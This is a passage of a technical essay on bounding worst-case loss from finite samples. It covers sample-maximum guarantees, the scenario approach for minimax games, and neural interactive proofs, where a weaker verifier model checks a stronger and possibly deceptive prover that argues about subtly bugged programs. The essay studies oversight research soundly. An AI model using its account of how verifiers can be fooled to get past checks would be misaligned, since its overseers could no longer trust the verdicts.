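Farnia and Ozdaglar's bound for general games, which assumes no convexity or concavity, can be made small by shrinking the training steps, but this also limits how far the model can move. The bound requires the step size at step t to be at most c/t, where c is a constant. With 50,000 images, five million steps, a loss of slope at most 1 and gradients that change by at most 100 per unit of distance, setting c = 0.1 gives a bound of about 23, although the loss can't exceed 1. Setting c = 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.000003, but the model can then move at most 0.016 from its starting point during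 training.

Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain no bound for general games when the adversary fully maximises its objective at every step, because its best response can change abruptly.

A stable algorithm may still produce a poor model when the adversary is shared, as in the game where the learner retreats to w = 0. In Ozdaglar and colleagues' bound on the primal gap, the term for the empirical capacity C_e does not depend on the training algorithm, so making the algorithm more stable can't reduce that term.

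## Can a finite sample bound the loss on the worst input?

The bounds so far limit an expected loss, even when the adversary alters every scan. Now suppose the adversary may pick any input at all. The model's worst-input loss is then

W(w) = max over z of f(w;z)

and the natural estimate of it is the sample maximum,

W_S(w) = max over i of f(w;z_i)

The largest loss in the sample is never above the worst-case loss W(w), but without further assumptions we can't tell from the sample how far below it is. We can only use the sample to bound the share of new inputs whose loss is above that largest loss.

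### Why McDiarmid's inequality does not help

Replacing one data point can raise the sample maximum from 0 to 1, the full range of the loss. Every c_i in the bounded differences property is therefore 1, and the 95% margin is √(n ln 20 / 2). This margin grows with n, and for 3,000 inputs it is 67, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

A sharper inequality would not solve the problem, because a finite sample can miss the inputs with high loss. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its worst-case loss W(w) is 1. The probability that a sample of n inputs misses all the inputs with loss 1 is (1 − p)^n.

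| Share of bad inputs | Chance that 3,000 inputs miss them all | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 10⁻¹² | 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.7% | 3,000,000 |

In the last row, the sample maximum is 0 on 99.7% of samples. It hardly varies, but it concentrates around the wrong value.

No other calculation from the same losses can do better. Suppose a rule gives an upper limit on W(w) that is correct with 95% confidence for every distribution. For the classifier above, the rule must give 1 on at least 95% of samples, however small p is. When p is tiny, nearly all of these samples contain only zeros, like samples from a perfect classifier. The rule must therefore give 1 about 95% of the time for a perfect classifier too.

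### What the sample maximum does guarantee

If the model w is chosen before the sample is drawn, the probability that a fresh input has a loss above W_S(w) is, with 95% confidence, at most ln(20)/n.

To prove this, for any share ε, let m be the lowest loss that at most a share ε of inputs exceed. If V is greater than ε, the sample maximum must be below m, so all n sampled losses are below m. Each is below m with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that they all are is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) to 0.05 gives ε = ln(20)/n.

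If the highest loss on 3,000 scans is 0.2, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of new scans have a loss above 0.2. This limit does not depend on the number of pixels or the range of the loss.

The bound does not limit the loss on those remaining scans. A group of hospitals that reads a million scans a year could see up to about 1,000 with losses above 0.2, and some of those losses could be 1. The bound also assumes that fresh inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker who can choose the input breaks this assumption and can pick a high-loss scan every time.

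If the learner uses the sample to choose among a million models, the union bound replaces ln 20 with ln(1,000,000/0.05), or 16.8. With 3,000 inputs, at most 0.56% of fresh inputs then have a loss above the chosen model's sample maximum. Reducing this bound to 0.1% takes about 16,800 inputs.

### The scenario approach

The union bound gives no limit when there are infinitely many models. The scenario approach, which control engineers use for decisions under uncertainty, instead counts how many of the sampled points determine the solution. Suppose the learner chooses a model w and a level m to minimise m subject to f(w;z_i) ≤ m for every sampled input z_i. Each input is a scenario that rules out the pairs (w,m) for which its loss is above m. The violation probability is the chance that a new input rules out the chosen pair.

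*A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Peng, Chen and Johansson, 2025) applies this idea to games with a known payoff and uncertain constraints on both players. The payoff need not be convex for one player or concave for the other. Each scenario permits only some choices, and in the sample game the players may use only choices that all n scenarios permit. A violation occurs when a new scenario forbids either player's choice.

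Their bound depends on the complexity k, the smallest number of sampled scenarios that would produce the same solution on their own. With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation probability is at most 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(δ/(n+1)) × Σ C(j,k) t^(j−k) = C(n,k) t^(n−k)

The sum runs over j from k to n, and C(j,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from j. If k = n, the limit is 1.

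For a fixed model, the input with the highest loss determines m by itself, so k = 1. With 3,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of 0.23%. This is looser than the 0.1% from the direct argument because the formula has to hold for whatever k turns out to be. If ten inputs determine both the model and the level, the limit is about 0.7%, even if the class of models is infinite. The formula gives no guarantee for a neural network whose weights depend on every training point.

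Peng and colleagues tested the bound on a small power-scheduling game with five generators and uncertain demand. They drew between 1 and 100 scenarios, 200 times for each number, and set the confidence to 99%. The violation probability exceeded the bound in two of the 20,000 runs. In this game only the highest and lowest draws restrict the players, so k is at most 2. With 100 scenarios and k = 2, the bound is about 11%, while the average violation probability is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

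The proof for games has a gap. It relies on a general theorem which requires that the solution stay the same whenever new scenarios still permit it. In a game this can fail, because new scenarios can also take options away from the adversary. Suppose the learner's loss depends on the two players' choices as follows:

| Learner's choice | Adversary plays 0 | Adversary plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 |
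| b | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The learner picks a, and the adversary responds with 0. If a new scenario forbids the adversary's option 1, the worst loss of b falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and the learner switches to b, even though the scenario still permits the old solution. The proof assumes the adversary keeps its best response to every choice the learner could make, not just the one the learner made. The scheduling test could not reveal this gap, because restricting the adversary there lowers the loss of every plan by the same amount.

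A weaker bound still holds for games. It follows from the compression argument used to prove the guarantee for the first general robust learner, with scenarios in place of training examples. With k = 1 and 3,000 scenarios, the bound is about 0.6% instead of 0.23%. The 0.23% bound still applies to a learner who chooses only w and m, because adding an input whose loss is already below m can't make another pair (w, m) better than the chosen one.

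### A verifier that must not be fooled on any input

Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, offer guarantees for every input. A trusted verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the probability that it answers ten such questions correctly is 1/1,024.

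This guarantee holds for every pair of networks and needs no data. The probability comes from the verifier's coin flips instead of a distribution over inputs.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train neural networks to play both roles. Their main example is a verifier that must decide whether a program matches its written description. Nobody can write a formal test for this, so the verifier must learn from labelled examples which questions to ask, and the difficulty with finite samples applies here too.

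Let w be a pair of strategies, one for each player, and let f(w;z) be the probability that the verifier's verdict on program z is wrong. Let W₁ be the largest value of f(w;z) over all correct programs, and W₀ the largest over all incorrect ones. A proof system is valid if W₁ + W₀ is below 1 and the limit on W₀ holds for any prover, including a deceptive one. A verifier that ignores the program and accepts with a fixed probability q has W₁ = 1 − q and W₀ = q, which sum to 1.

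In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's games, the verifier minimises W₁ + W₀ and the prover minimises W₁ − W₀, where W₁ and W₀ are the verifier's worst-case losses on correct and incorrect programs. Both players benefit when the verifier accepts correct programs, but the prover also benefits when it accepts incorrect ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid proof systems are the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds. If the worst-case losses are replaced with average losses, an equilibrium may not be valid, because the verifier can do worse on rare programs in order to do better on common ones.

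### When minimising the average loss is enough

Most training minimises the average loss on the sample. Let ŵ be the result, and let min W and min W_S be the smallest worst-input loss and the smallest sample maximum that any w attains. Hammond and Adam-Day give two properties that together limit the worst-input loss of ŵ:

- Worst-case uniform convergence: for any ε and δ, a large enough sample ensures that W(w) − W_S(w) ≤ ε for all w at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.
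- Worst-case robustness: for any ε and δ, a large enough sample ensures that W_S(ŵ) − min W_S ≤ ρ(S) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ρ(S) is an allowance that may depend on the sample.

Their Proposition 9 states that if both properties hold and the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

W(ŵ) − min W ≤ ρ(S) + ε

The proof splits the left-hand side into three brackets:

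[ W(ŵ) − W_S(ŵ) ] + [ W_S(ŵ) − min W_S ] + [ min W_S − min W ]

If the sample is large enough for both properties to hold with ε/2 and δ/2, then the first bracket is at most ε/2 by uniform convergence, and the second is at most ρ(S) + ε/2 by robustness. The last bracket is never positive, because the largest loss on the sample can't exceed the largest loss on all inputs. By the union bound, the total probability of failure is at most δ.

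With a shared adversary, the last bracket was hard to bound because the adversary could overfit to the sample. Here the sample only restricts the adversary, and the first bracket is the harder one to bound.

Worst-case uniform convergence fails if the class contains models whose errors can be arbitrarily rare, because for any sample size some model has a loss of 1 on inputs that the sample will almost certainly miss. The robustness property always holds if ρ(S) is large enough, but the proposition then gives no useful bound. For example, suppose one model has a loss of 1 on one sampled input in 1,000 and 0 on the others, while another has a loss of 0.01 on all of them. Their average losses are 0.001 and 0.01, so minimising the average selects the first model, and ρ(S) must be about 0.99.

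### How strong the assumptions are

Hammond and Adam-Day support the two properties with an example in which the set of inputs is closed and bounded and the loss has slope at most L in the input. They cover the inputs with K balls of radius ε/(2L). If every ball has probability at least p, the chance that a sample of n inputs misses at least one ball is at most K(1 − p)^n. If the sample hits every ball, each input is within ε/L of a sampled one, so its loss is at most ε higher than at that sampled input.

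The sample size this requires is about ln(K/δ)/p. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and L = 1. For ε = 0.1, we need 10 balls per dimension:

| Dimensions | Balls | Inputs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 51 |
| 2 | 100 | 757 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 9,900 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 260 billion |

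The exponential growth is unavoidable for the class of all functions with this slope, because if a region contains no sampled input, some function in the class is zero at every sampled input and has a peak in that region.

For programs the slope condition is even harder to meet. In the experiment described below, a buggy program typically differs from the correct one by seven single-character edits. A verifier that accepts both has a loss of 0 on one and 1 on the other, so its slope is at least 1/7 per edit. Reaching ε = 0.1 would therefore require a sampled program within 0.7 edits of every program, so the sample would have to contain every possible program.

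For the robustness property, the example also assumes that near-worst inputs are common. For every model, at least a share φ(τ) of inputs must have a loss within τ of its worst. The average loss of ŵ is then at least φ(τ)(W(ŵ) − τ). The allowance is W(ŵ) minus the largest value of this lower bound over τ:

ρ(S) = min over τ of [ (1 − φ(τ)) W(ŵ) + φ(τ) τ ]

The property follows in three steps. Any model's maximum loss on the sample is at least its average loss on the sample. That average is at least the average for ŵ, the model with the lowest average loss on the sample. With enough data, the sample average for ŵ is close to its expected loss, which is at least W(ŵ) − ρ(S).

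This calculation also shows that ρ(S) is at least the difference between the worst-input loss of ŵ and its average loss. If a verifier is wrong 1% of the time on average but always wrong on some program, ρ(S) is at least 0.99. Since no loss exceeds 1, the bound then rules out almost nothing. The proposition is useful only when the average loss is already close to the worst. Hammond and Adam-Day present it as a sketch of the conditions under which ordinary training is enough, and accept that optimising for the worst case is intractable for very complex problems.

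### Searching for bad inputs

Another option is to add a player that looks for bad inputs. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, this adversary picks one correct program and one incorrect program to maximise the verifier's errors on them. The other two players' losses then use the errors on these two programs in place of W₁ and W₀. An adversary that plays its best response picks the worst program of each kind, so the equilibria are the same as before.

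The adversary must be able to produce any program and know whether it is correct, which requires much more than a fixed set of labelled examples. But chosen examples can be far more informative than random ones. For example, ten well-chosen readings are enough to locate a fever threshold between 36 and 42 degrees to within 0.01 degrees, since each can halve the remaining range. With readings drawn uniformly at random between 36 and 42 degrees, it takes about 2,800 to have a 95% chance of success.

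Searching works when the losses on inputs already tried help the adversary choose the next one. If a single bad input is hidden among N equally plausible ones, the adversary has to try about half of them on average. An unsuccessful search doesn't by itself rule out a bad input, because the highest loss the adversary finds is only a lower bound on W(w). For example, a gradient attack on an image can miss the worst alteration.

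In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, the slides for their conference talk, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) say that the equilibria are hard to reach because they combine worst-case losses with a fixed order of play, and that training algorithms still need much progress.

### The code-validation experiment

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on Python programs from APPS, a collection of coding problems with human solutions and automatic tests. For each of 4,877 problems, they took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. They checked that the altered program was still valid Python but failed at least one test. They held out 10% of the data for testing.

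GPT-4o played the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. In the simplest protocol, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In others, the verifier can question one prover, question two provers that can't communicate with each other, or listen to two provers argue for opposite verdicts. Both models went through eight rounds of expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the conversations in which it earned a reward.

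Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The two question-and-answer protocols, one with a single prover and the other with two, gained the most, around 11%. The debate protocol did worse, partly because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that it is easier to argue for rejecting a program, which takes only one bug, than for accepting it, which means defending every line.

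One study measured worst-case performance by running ten conversations about each test program and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Most protocols had a significantly smaller share of such programs than the verifier alone, and questioning two provers gave the smallest. The study then changed the training by replacing the verifier's verdict with the correct label in some conversations, starting at 80% and falling to none by the end. Under every protocol, this reduced the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times, and debate did particularly well.

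This measure detects programs that fool the verifier in almost every conversation. If the verifier is wrong 90% of the time on a program, it has a 35% chance of being wrong in all ten conversations, and if it is wrong half the time, the chance is 0.1%. Because the measure is an average over test programs, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and with about 490 test problems it gives a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points for a trained verifier. The experiment can therefore estimate how common such programs are, but a measured share of zero wouldn't rule them out.

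The test programs were also not the hardest possible. GPT-4o-mini wrote the bugs without seeing how the verifier would respond, and no adversary searched for programs that would fool the verifier. Letting the prover also choose which program to submit would make the test more demanding.
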